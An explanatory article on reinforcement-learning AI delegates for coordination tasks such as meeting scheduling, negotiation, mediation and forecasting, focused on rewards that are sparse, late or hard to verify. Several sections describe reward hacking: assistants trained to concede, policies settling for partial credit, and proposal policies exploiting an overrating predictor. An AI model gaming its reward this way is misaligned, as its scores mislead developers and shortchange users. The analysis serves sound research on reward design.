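# Training AI systems on coordination tasks whose results are hard to verify

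## What makes the result of a coordination task hard to check

The result of a coordination task depends on how the actions of two or more parties fit together. Scheduling is the simplest example, since a meeting takes place only if everyone turns up at the same hour. Other examples are bargaining over a price, mediating a quarrel, dividing work within a team and keeping to an agreement after signing it. Language models already do some of this work on people's behalf. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a delegate. A delegate holds a user's preferences, has the authority to act on them, and often faces a party whose aims differ from the user's.

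Developers build coordination skills partly through reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from scores on repeated attempts. This works best when a computer program can score every attempt. No such program exists for much of coordination, so developers must score attempts another way or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over.

Booking meetings is one of the easier coordination tasks that people hope to build AI systems for. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes six main tools. Forethought thinks the most achievable is fast facilitation, in which a system interviews 3 to 300 people separately, drafts a summary of where they agree, and revises it until a proposal has broad backing. In automated negotiation, each party's delegate talks to a neutral mediator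 that hears private information from every side and searches for deals. Cheap arbitration would send contract disputes to an AI adjudicator, with human appeal. Background networking would find people who would benefit from meeting each other. The last two tools are for oversight. One compares an institution's public claims with its internal records, and the other lets an AI auditor read an organisation's confidential data and report to a partner whether the organisation is keeping its side of a deal. Forethought adds two supporting technologies, delegates that draw out what a person wants and "charter tech", which forecasts how an institution's rules will work in practice.

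### Scores and what they stand for

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. The policy attempts a task, and a grader gives the complete attempt, or rollout, a numerical score called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's weights to make its behavior in high-scoring rollouts more likely, and the process repeats with the adjusted model. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, point out that the learning comes from differences in score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common update method, compares several attempts at the same task, so it has no basis for adjusting the model if they all earn the same reward.

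In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy says a task is verifiable only if the model can start it afresh, the model can make many attempts, and an automated process can reward each one.

A verifiable reward is a training score that a fixed rule or program computes from the result, with no judgement involved. In maths, the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, write this as

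$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ the reference answer. The reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if they are not, and the equivalence sign can let harmless differences of format through, so that 0.5 matches 1/2. In programming, the grader runs a suite of tests on the model's code and pays out if they pass. Training on scores of this kind goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Such scores are cheap and come out the same every time, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, they are also hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal".

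A proxy reward is the score that a developer uses in training in place of the quality the developer really wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs by their true worth. Reward hacking can follow, in which the policy raises the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. The paper proved that if the policy can be any rule, including one that randomises, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. More unhackable proxies are possible when the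 set of policies is restricted.

A verifiable reward is usually a proxy too. Wang and colleagues observe that a maths checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a lucky guess with invented working as to a sound derivation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the more general point that even when a program can check an output, the check usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

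### Booking one meeting

Suppose Ruth and Tomas need to meet for an hour next Tuesday. Each has an assistant, a language model with access only to that person's calendar, and the assistants exchange messages until they agree on a time. Four slots are free on both calendars. If asked, each person would rate the slots from 0 to 1 as follows, with no meeting worth 0.

| Slot | Worth to Ruth | Worth to Tomas |
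|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 11:00 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 14:00 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 16:00 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A program with access to both calendars can confirm that the assistants entered the same slot, that it lasts an hour and that it clashes with nothing. All four slots pass these checks. If the reward depends only on them, an assistant that holds out for 11:00 on Ruth's behalf scores no higher than one that accepts 16:00 as soon as Tomas's assistant proposes it, and it runs a greater risk of ending with no meeting. So training favours giving in. The assistants book meetings more often, but at worse times for Ruth. This is reward hacking, even though no assistant cheats and the checker has no bug. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests AI agents that negotiate over calendars and purchases, addresses this gap by scoring how good the slot was for the user as well as whether the agents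 booked one.

The calendar check is one-sided, in the sense used in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026). It can reliably reject some bad results, such as a clash, but cannot confirm that a result is good. Scoring the slot itself requires the numbers in the table, and outside an example those numbers are only half-formed in two people's heads. The table also leaves out some of what Ruth and Tomas care about, such as whether the deal was fair and whether they will find it easier or harder to work together afterwards. There is no agreed score for either.

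### Five reasons the result resists a score

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Maths with an answer key has the first four. Coordination results are hard to check for five reasons, which only partly match Wei's list.

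People disagree about what a good result is, and can still disagree when they have all the facts. An umpire with the whole table above could apply either of two standard rules from bargaining theory, which pick different outcomes. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. Here it picks 11:00, with a product of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, against 0.36 for 14:00 and 0.20 for each of the others. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained, so it picks 14:00, where each gets 60 per cent of their best. (Strictly, both rules let the parties draw lots between outcomes, which this example leaves out.) Ruth can argue for the first rule and Tomas for the second, both in good faith. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two rules to illustrate how one side's idea of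 a fair outcome can look like exploitation to the other.

Choosing a standard for judging the result is a problem specific to tasks in which the parties' interests partly conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) finds this problem in asymmetric bargaining but not in purely cooperative games. It treats each principle of choice as a welfare function, a formula that turns the parties' gains into one number. A program can compute any welfare function, but somebody has to pick one first. If a developer writes the Nash rule into the reward, the trained assistant will apply that rule in every later negotiation, including those with assistants whose developers picked another. Agreement between the parties doesn't settle whether a result is good, because the result may harm other people. Forethought warns that its own tools could be used for price-fixing, and the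 participants would presumably rate that result very highly.

Much of coordination is also hard to check because the results take a long time to appear. Wei's example of a claim that takes far longer to check than to make is a novel diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to test. If being squeezed into 9:00 makes Tomas slower to answer Ruth's next request, that will show only in the spring, long after the training run has ended, and by then many other things will have affected how the two get on. When the task is to keep an agreement, delay is unavoidable, because there is nothing to check on the day of signing. This is different from a reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation, which Hua and colleagues describe as usual in negotiation training. In that case the learner does get a score, but has to work out which message earned it, a problem known as credit assignment.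 Microsoft's benchmark treats each task as an independent encounter, and Microsoft lists the absence of reputation and long-term relationships among the benchmark's limitations.

The result of a coordination task is hard to check because only one version of the conversation takes place. If the assistants settle on 14:00, the transcript doesn't show whether Tomas's assistant would have accepted 11:00 had Ruth's asked once more. The problem is worse in mediation, where a settlement between two neighbours may have averted a lawsuit, or the quarrel may have been ending anyway. Researchers get around this by constructing the scenarios themselves. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each assistant a private calendar and plants a workable schedule before filling the rest with other commitments. A solver that sees every calendar then computes the best schedule for comparison. *What Makes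 a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of every scenario that differ in one private fact, chosen so that no plan is right in both. An agent that makes the same offer each time must therefore fail at least one. Outside constructed scenarios, the best available check is something like Forethought's proposal to run automated arbitration alongside ordinary arbitration on the same disputes. This produces two rulings to compare, but only one takes effect, so the consequences of the other remain unknown.

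Both the calendar check and the solver rely on information that no real participant has. Ruth's assistant does not know how Tomas rates the slots, Tomas's does not know how Ruth rates them, and an outside grader knows neither person's ratings. Even Ruth may never have ranked her Tuesday slots. Microsoft assumes that the assistant has a numerical value for every slot, either from the user or inferred from past calendars. Scoring by declared preferences can also give people a reason to misstate them. If Tomas rates everything except 16:00 at zero, the Nash rule picks 16:00. Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, it will sometimes be worthwhile to misstate one's position to a mediator unless the system gives up many good deals. Privacy also limits what a grader can check. Zou and colleagues want assistants to share when a person is free without revealing why a slot is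 taken, and a grader that had to read everything would undo that.

The result of a coordination task depends on the other party, whereas a maths answer is right whoever wrote the question. If Ruth's assistant opens with "eleven or two?", it may get 11:00 from an accommodating assistant, stall against a stubborn one, and show a sharp one exactly how far Ruth will bend. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the other party's ability to adapt, which makes an action's value depend on what it reveals and the responses it provokes. The score therefore reflects both parties, and luck can pass for skill, since an assistant that accepts the first offer does well whenever that offer happens to be good. Microsoft addresses luck by also scoring the process, for instance whether the agent looked at its user's situation before agreeing, and controls for the partner by using the same counterpart for every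 model under test. This makes scores comparable, but they measure only how well a model does against that counterpart. Training a policy against copies of itself, known as self-play, changes the partner, but the result still depends on who the partner is.

### Hard in principle, or only unbuilt

Some results are hard to check only because nobody has done the preparation yet. Wei notes that work in advance can make an awkward check trivial. Once somebody has written the answer key or the test cases, each attempt takes almost no effort to grade. The same is true of much of coordination. When designers invent Ruth and Tomas, they also write down the ratings, so the grader has access to the private preferences and the best slot is known. They can choose the partners or draw them from a varied pool. They can also simulate later meetings, though the simulation is only as good as their guesses about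 how people hold grudges. Forethought suggests this kind of groundwork for facilitation tools, in the form of games and test environments with clear "win" and "failure" modes.

Such a check applies only to the invented world and gives no information about what the real Ruth wants. Training on it helps her only to the extent that made-up preferences resemble real ones. This obstacle is practical, though, and more or better scenarios would reduce it.

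More effort does not reduce disagreement over fairness in the same way. Ruth and Tomas could agree beforehand that equal shares are fair, and a program could check the slot against that rule, but their dispute would then be about which rule to choose. Microsoft acknowledges that the outcomes of tasks such as drafting sensitive messages or handling team dynamics "may resist a single score".

Most real tasks mix the two. Dash and colleagues describe many instructions as only partly verifiable, with several requirements of which a response may meet only some. Kang and colleagues split their scoring in a similar way. A program confirms that both parties recorded the same plan and that it satisfies each side's private conditions, while a model judge, a language model that grades the conversation, checks for things like a claim to authority that the speaker does not have. *What Broke & Why* advises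 making the task verifiable if at all possible. For a meeting between strangers who will never deal with each other again, that may leave out little that matters. For Ruth and Tomas, who share an office, cutting the task down to its checkable part leaves out their working relationship, which may matter more to both of them than the difference between eleven and two.

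## Learning from rewards that are rare or arrive late

When a program can check part of a coordination task, it usually gives one score after the last message, and early in training that score is nearly always zero. Researchers call such infrequent rewards sparse. Other results, such as whether two parties kept an agreement, are known only after training has ended. In both cases, what a model can learn depends on how the training method turns scores into updates.

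### Eight attempts at one task

GRPO takes the scores of several attempts at the same task, here eight, and converts each into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. The update makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the step small, a clip removes any gain from shifting a probability by more than about 20 per cent in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a frozen copy of the original model.

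In a win-or-lose task, a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. If two of the eight attempts win, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each win then gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each loss gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other splits work out as follows.

| Wins out of 8 | Advantage of each win | Advantage of each loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
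| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts lose, or all eight win, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations then set the advantages to zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. If the policy wins a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the chance that a group contains both wins and losses is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

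The share of eight-attempt groups that change the model at all is 99 per cent at a 50 per cent success rate, 57 per cent at 10 per cent, and only 8 per cent at 1 per cent. A developer who runs 800 attempts at a 1 per cent success rate therefore gets about eight groups that change the model. Larger groups help, but Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) show in *Explorer-Zero* that group size has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate, as tasks get harder. A developer needs 84 attempts per task at a 1 per cent success rate to match what eight attempts give at 10 per cent.

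Success can be too common for a model to learn from, as well as too rare. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that rewrites users' questions into search queries. With a hit-or-miss reward, scores differed within only 6.5 per cent of groups of eight rewrites, and all eight failed in about 18 per cent of groups. If both figures describe the same groups, every rewrite succeeded in roughly three quarters of them.

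Even a group that produces an update can push the model the wrong way. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a group produces an update without containing any example of a rare way of winning. Suppose the policy wins half its attempts, and one attempt in twenty wins by an unusual approach, such as asking about the other person's day before proposing a time. The chance is then 45 per cent for groups of two, 66 per cent for groups of eight and 19 per cent for groups of 32. When this happens, the update strengthens the common approach and can displace the unusual one, which may be the one that works on a less accommodating partner. Plyusov and colleagues give less weight to groups that mostly win. With groups of eight, the share of maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 tries then rose from 64.1 to 70.3 per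 cent.

### One score for a whole conversation

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This is crude for a maths proof and worse for a long conversation. Suppose Ruth's assistant sends ten messages and secures 11:00, and only two of the eight attempts in the group do that well. Its third message mentioned that Ruth could manage 16:00 if necessary. This was a mistake, but Tomas's assistant didn't exploit it. The update reinforces the mistake as strongly as the message that secured 11:00, because the tokens in both have an advantage of +1.73.

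Over enough groups the error averages out, because conversations containing the blunder win less often. But it takes many groups. In any one update the message that mattered sits among nine others that receive the same push by accident, and a longer conversation adds more accidents. The other party adds noise of its own. Tomas's assistant may answer the same opening differently each time, so one attempt can lose to a reply that the other seven never faced. (When several agents share one score, the same problem arises between agents as well as between messages.)

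### Remedies and what they risk

The most direct remedy is partial credit. If only 9:00 counts as a win for Ruth, conversations that settle on 11:00, 14:00 and 16:00 all get a reward of zero. If the reward is instead the slot's value to her, they get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and GRPO can rank them.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using groups of five attempts, and changed only the reward. The first version gave 1 for an answer that matched the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. The second rewarded overlap in words with the reference. The third also rewarded overlap, but gave at least 0.1 to any wrong answer in the right format. They ran each version with three random seeds and tested it on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks,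 six of which were not used in training. Before training, the model matched the reference exactly on 9.2 per cent of questions. After up to 180 training steps, the exact-match version reached 27.1 per cent on average, the overlap version 30.5 and the version with the minimum 30.7. The exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even though the test measured exact matches.

The evidence for that ranking is decent but limited. If the reward made no difference, the chance that a version named in advance would come last with all three seeds is 1/27, or about 4 per cent. The chance that any one of the three versions would do so is 11 per cent. When Jayadas and colleagues let the longer runs continue, the exact-match version came last with only two of the three seeds, so it may partly just learn more slowly at first. They also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they reported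 results on.

Their explanation, which the arithmetic supports, is that exact matches are rare, so most groups score all zeros. They did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so they could not confirm this, though the exact-match runs did have the smallest updates. On questions needing several searches, the exact-match model left 22.8 per cent of attempts unfinished, against 12.7 and 5.0 per cent for the other two models, but among attempts that finished after two searches it was the most accurate of the three. Under an exact-match reward, a wrong answer and an endless search both score zero, so the model has little reason to stop searching. A negotiating assistant that scores zero both for a mediocre deal and for running out of time would have the same trouble closing a deal.

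Partial credit also has to point the right way. Bansal and colleagues replaced their hit-or-miss reward with a graded one that measured how well each query retrieved the answer. The share of groups with a signal rose from 6.5 to 41.4 per cent, yet the trained model found the answer in its top three results 71.94 per cent of the time, against 71.91 for leaving the user's question alone. Only when they added a rubric, which they distilled from experts' comments on about 100 examples, did the figure reach 74 per cent. (A rubric brings its own opportunities for reward hacking.)

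The main risk is that the policy learns to settle for partial credit. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a booked meeting and 0.4 for narrowing the choice to two slots. If trying to book works 30 per cent of the time and otherwise wrecks the talks and gets no reward, an assistant gets more reward on average by stopping at two slots, and training produces assistants that never book anything. The small search agents showed a mild form of this. In the longest set of runs, the version with the 0.1 minimum had the highest peak training reward but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, because it was rewarded for well-formatted wrong answers.

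Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding intermediate rewards, or "shaping" the reward, doesn't change which policy is best if each extra reward equals the change in a fixed measure of how promising the situation is, with the measure set to zero at the end. The extra rewards then add up to the same constant for every complete attempt at a task. This makes them useless to plain GRPO, which uses only each attempt's total and would add that constant to all eight. Partial credit that does help GRPO falls outside the theorem, so somebody has to check that it doesn't reward the wrong thing.

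Intermediate checks let a program give partial credit for parts of a long task. Explorer-Zero generates these checks automatically. One model, the proposer, explores a simulated environment such as a household or a set of phone apps, carries out a task it made up, and saves a snapshot of the environment after each subtask and at the end. A second model, the solver, attempts the task from the same starting point. It earns 1 if its final state matches the proposer's, and otherwise the fraction of subtask snapshots it reached. Eight failed attempts now get the same reward only if they all completed the same number of subtasks. If failed attempts are equally likely to complete none, one or two, that happens in about one of every 2,187 groups of eight.

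On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.7 per cent of tasks. It completed 62.7 per cent when trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that people had written, and 45.8 per cent when trained without subtasks. Removing the subtasks changed the generated tasks as well as the reward, so this last comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks. The benefit was concentrated on tasks with many dependent steps.

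The reward formula has two gaps that would matter in coordination tasks. An attempt that reaches every checkpoint but gets the final state wrong earns 1, the same as a success. A checkpoint also counts even if the solver later undoes it, so an assistant that books a room and then cancels it keeps the credit for booking.

A learned value function gives each message its own score when the conversation as a whole gets only one. A second network, often called a critic, learns to estimate from any point in a conversation how well it will end, and each message's score is the change in that estimate. If the critic rates Ruth's prospects at 0.7 before her assistant mentions 16:00 and 0.5 afterwards, the message scores −0.2, even if the conversation goes on to succeed. PPO uses a critic. GRPO, a later simplification of PPO, does not, and Jayadas and colleagues note that this roughly halves the memory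 and computation for training, since the critic is typically as large as the policy. The critic also has to learn from the same scarce scores. At a 1 per cent success rate it can be nearly right by predicting failure everywhere, which gives the policy no useful signal. In coordination tasks, its estimates describe the partners it trained with and become inaccurate when the partner changes.

Developers can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins by training the model to copy good attempts by people or a stronger model. Raising it from 1 to 10 per cent increases the share of useful groups from 8 to 57 per cent. Jayadas and colleagues cite earlier work in which search training failed on models as small as theirs until the models copied a larger teacher, though their own run succeeded without a teacher. The model may also pick up the demonstrator's habits, and GRPO can reinforce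 only behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. If every demonstration opens with a concession, attempts in which the assistant doesn't concede first may not appear in any group of eight.

Giving the model easier tasks first can also increase the share of groups that carry a signal. Explorer-Zero rewards its proposer with $1 - |2\hat{p} - 1|$, where $\hat{p}$ is the solver's success rate on the proposed task. The reward is highest at a 50 per cent success rate, where 99 per cent of groups of eight carry a signal, and falls to zero for tasks that the solver always or never completes, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves. Liu and colleagues also used this training as a warm-up for reinforcement learning on human-written tasks, and the final success rate on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated experiments, rose from 49.6 to 63.3 per cent.

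A 50 per cent success rate is an imperfect sign that a task is useful for training, however, because a task decided by luck can have the same rate. An assistant learns nothing from trying to arrange a meeting if the other assistant accepts or refuses at random. Easy coordination tasks also tend to have partners who give in easily, and an assistant that spends its early training with such partners may learn to open with demands.

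### Results that arrive months later

None of this helps when the result does not exist yet. Some results eventually arrive, such as whether a forecast comes true or whether two firms keep their agreement for a year. Others can never be observed, such as whether a mediated settlement prevented a lawsuit. Plans fall in between. If a planner writes down what should happen and by when, a grader can score those predictions later. But this rewards foresight more than planning, since a planner who correctly predicts that a terrible plan will fail gets full marks.

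Researchers have trained most directly on late results in forecasting. The usual reward is the negative Brier score, $-(p - z)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave and $z$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 80 per cent earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. On average, a model earns the most by reporting the probability it believes. The score also varies continuously with the forecast, so eight attempts at the same question rarely earn the same reward.

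The obvious approach is to wait for the outcome. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the system gives a model 500 questions each evening about events due the next day and stores its searches and forecasts. The following evening, it fetches the answers, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Three small models improved in accuracy and calibration over eight days. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Even with a one-day delay, 35.65 per cent of questions had no answer that could be retrieved on time, and Han and colleagues discarded them. They name longer delays as an open problem.

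Most projects avoid waiting for outcomes by training on past events. *OpenForecaster*, a post about one such project, explains that a model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff, so last month's news can stand in for the future. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions that had already resolved, using a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score and showing the model only articles from before each question's cutoff date. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. A model seven times the size without this training scored 0.211. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes similar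 training on about 10,000 questions. The training raised an open 120-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, slightly above the leading general models it was compared with.

In both projects the articles or research notes were fixed before training, so the model learned to weigh evidence but not to find it. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search while it trained on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25, and it scored 0.254 on a Brier-type measure, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256), at about 5 per cent of the cost.

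*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets several training tasks from each slow result by asking the model for forecasts on several dates before the event, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. The model's score on a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when it was trained on one date per event. The gain was largest for forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

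Ye and colleagues also found that GRPO's standard formula distorts probabilities. If the evidence supports a probability of 80 per cent and a group's forecasts cluster around that figure, the rewards in the group differ about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the update four times as much when the event doesn't happen. By their formula, the model's effective training target becomes 94 per cent, and it rises further as the forecasts do. In their experiments, the standard formula made models overconfident but left them about as accurate at choosing the most likely answer. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation fixes the problem, and Turtel and colleagues and Mantic also do this.

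They also tried letting the model keep a notebook from one forecast date to the next, and it did slightly worse than without one. They suspect this is because each date earns its own reward, so a useful note gets no credit for the later forecast it improves. An assistant that works with Tomas for a long time would face the same problem with its notes on how he likes to be treated.

Real outcomes are also noisy, since an event sensibly forecast at 80 per cent still fails to happen one time in five. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), rewarding a model on a single outcome can lead it to produce reasoning that merely rationalises what happened. The model in *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* was first trained to predict Polymarket prices, which vary less than real outcomes and made training more stable. However, the price is only the crowd's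 opinion, and the model inherits the crowd's biases. The same work reports much larger gains after switching to real outcomes.

Forecasters can learn from past events, such as elections, only because their predictions don't affect the outcomes. An assistant's proposal changes what happens next, and historical records show only the consequences of proposals that people actually made. Past agreements therefore can't directly score a new one, but developers can use them to train or inform a model that predicts whether an agreement will last, then use that prediction as the reward.

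### Predicting the result and checking a few

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, built such a system for a different slow task, proposing changes to how a language model is trained. Testing a proposal requires training a model with it, which takes about 45 GPU-hours at one typical size. Reinforcement learning would need around 25,600 such tests, which would cost over $16 million.

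LM2LM replaces most real experiments with predictions. A frozen language model reads the records of 100 real experiments and estimates how much each new proposal would help. This estimate, adjusted to penalise repeated or unworkable proposals and favour varied ones, is the reward for the small model that writes the proposals. Three times during training, the system runs real experiments on the proposals the predictor rates highest and adds the results to the records. The whole run used 200 real experiments. On tasks kept out of training, the small model's proposals cut the loss of conventional language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. Proposals from GPT-6-sol, a much stronger model with 300 real records in its prompt, cut it by 0.006. Fine-tuning the small model to imitate past proposals, or only the successful ones, gave worse results on these tasks than not training it.

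The periodic checks were essential. When Lin and colleagues left the predictor with its original 100 records, its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72 per cent early in training to 37 per cent by the end, worse than chance, because training had steered the policy towards proposals that the predictor overrated. For one family of models, the predictor expected a change of optimizer to help when it actually hurt. Without correction, that change rose from 30 to 79 per cent of the policy's training proposals for that family. With correction, it fell to 8 per cent. Testing the highest-rated proposals gave an average gain of 0.017, while testing the same number at random during training gave 0.011. Errors do more damage when they concern proposals the policy is about to favour.

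The same scheme could in principle train a mediator. A predictor would use records of past settlements to estimate whether a new one will hold for six months, and that estimate would be the reward. The developer would follow up the settlements rated highest and use the results to correct the predictor. But Lin and colleagues could order a real experiment at any time. A developer of mediators would have to either pause training for six months before each correction or keep training against a predictor whose latest corrections reflect how the policy behaved six months earlier. Shorter checks, such as whether either side has complained within two weeks, would reduce the lag but be less closely tied to the result that matters. For results that never arrive, such as whether the settlement was fair, the developer would have no real outcomes to correct the predictor with, so the reward would remain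 an unchecked estimate.

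## Coordination tasks whose results can be scored by rule

A program can score the deal in an invented negotiation as soon as the talks end, provided the designer has specified what each party wants and it is clear when the parties have agreed, and on what. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out that a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their simulator gives each agent separate tools for making offers, answering them and sending messages, so a program can read the agreed price without interpreting the conversation.

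Programs can invent the preferences as well. Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, generated a new bargaining problem for every training game, each with several issues to settle and between 200 and 1,000 possible deals. The worth of a deal $\omega$ to one agent is

$$u(\omega) = \sum_b w(b)\, w_b(v_b)$$

where $w(b)$ is the weight of issue $b$ for that agent and $w_b(v_b)$ is the agent's rating, from 0 to 1, of the value agreed on that issue. Suppose a job applicant puts 60 per cent of the weight on salary and 40 per cent on location. A middling salary rated 0.5 and the favourite location then make a deal worth 0.7. The trained agent, a small network that exchanged offers without language, bargained well on new problems against simple scripted opponents, and much less well when the pool also included entrants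 from a negotiation competition.

### General-purpose models as delegates

SocialReasoning-Bench, which Microsoft released in May 2026, tests AI agents on calendar and buying tasks. It scores each result from 0 (the feasible outcome best for the other party) to 1 (the one best for the user). Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash against the same opponent. The models nearly always reached a deal, but their scores clustered near zero in the buying task and averaged below the midpoint in the calendar task. Telling the models to check every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's scores the most, by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the buying task, but barely changed GPT-4.1's results.

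For the process score, a program works out what a competent advocate would do at each decision, such as opening with the user's best option. The score is the share of decisions on which the agent did the same. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was both careless and unsuccessful in 95 per cent of buying tasks. The other three models bargained carefully in about 90 per cent of them but still got poor deals. Careful conduct, as the rule defines it, was evidently not enough to get a good price from that seller, so adding the process score to the reward might train agents to follow the rule without getting good prices.

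### Six negotiations and one small model

In August 2026 Hua and colleagues published SocialRL, a recipe for training delegates, and used it to train a model with 4 billion parameters in six domains. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, which they value differently. CaSiNo is the same kind of game with camping supplies, and Job Interview covers five terms of an employment contract. In Craigslist and Marketplace, a buyer and a seller haggle over one price. Calendar is about setting the time of a meeting. Marketplace and Calendar come from SocialReasoning-Bench. Every game ends with a single reward between 0 and 1, and running out of time earns 0.

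The Calendar reward is

$$r = \frac{v(t) - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

where $v(t)$ is the user's rating of the agreed slot, and $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the user's lowest and highest ratings among the slots free on both calendars. Ruth's ratings run from 0.2 to 1.0, so 9:00 scores 1, 11:00 scores 0.875, 14:00 scores 0.5 and 16:00 scores 0. Failing to book also scores 0. Ruth would rather meet at 16:00 than not at all, but her assistant would earn the same for either.

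For a price, the reward measures how far the deal lies along the corridor between the price that suits the buyer best and the price that suits the seller best:

$$r_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{p_{\max} - p}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}, \qquad r_{\text{seller}} = \frac{p - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

In Marketplace, $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price the seller would accept and $p_{\max}$ is the highest price the buyer would pay. If these are 80 and 120, a deal at 90 scores 30/40 = 0.75 for the buyer and 10/40 = 0.25 for the seller. Craigslist uses the buyer's target price as $p_{\min}$ and the listing price as $p_{\max}$. In both domains, a price outside this range gives each side a score of 0 or 1.

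Deals over several issues need more care, because the best a side can reasonably get depends on how much the two sides' preferences conflict. Suppose Ruth and Tomas are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. Ruth values the book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. Tomas values the book at 4, each hat at 0 and each ball at 2. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each of them.

| Ruth takes | Worth to Ruth | Tomas's share, to Tomas | Total | Who would rather swap? |
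|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hats | 6 | 10 | 16 | Nobody |
| Both hats, one ball | 7 | 8 | 15 | Nobody |
| Both hats, two balls | 8 | 6 | 14 | Nobody |
| Both hats, three balls | 9 | 4 | 13 | Tomas |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | Tomas |

All five deals are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other deal would help one side without hurting the other. The first three are also envy-free, since neither party would prefer the other's pile. For Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, Hua and colleagues set each side's reference point at the most it can get from a deal that is both Pareto-optimal and envy-free. That is 8 out of 10 points (0.8) for Ruth and all 10 for Tomas. In Job Interview, the reference is the deal that makes the worse-off side as well off as possible.

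The reward then follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point $m$:

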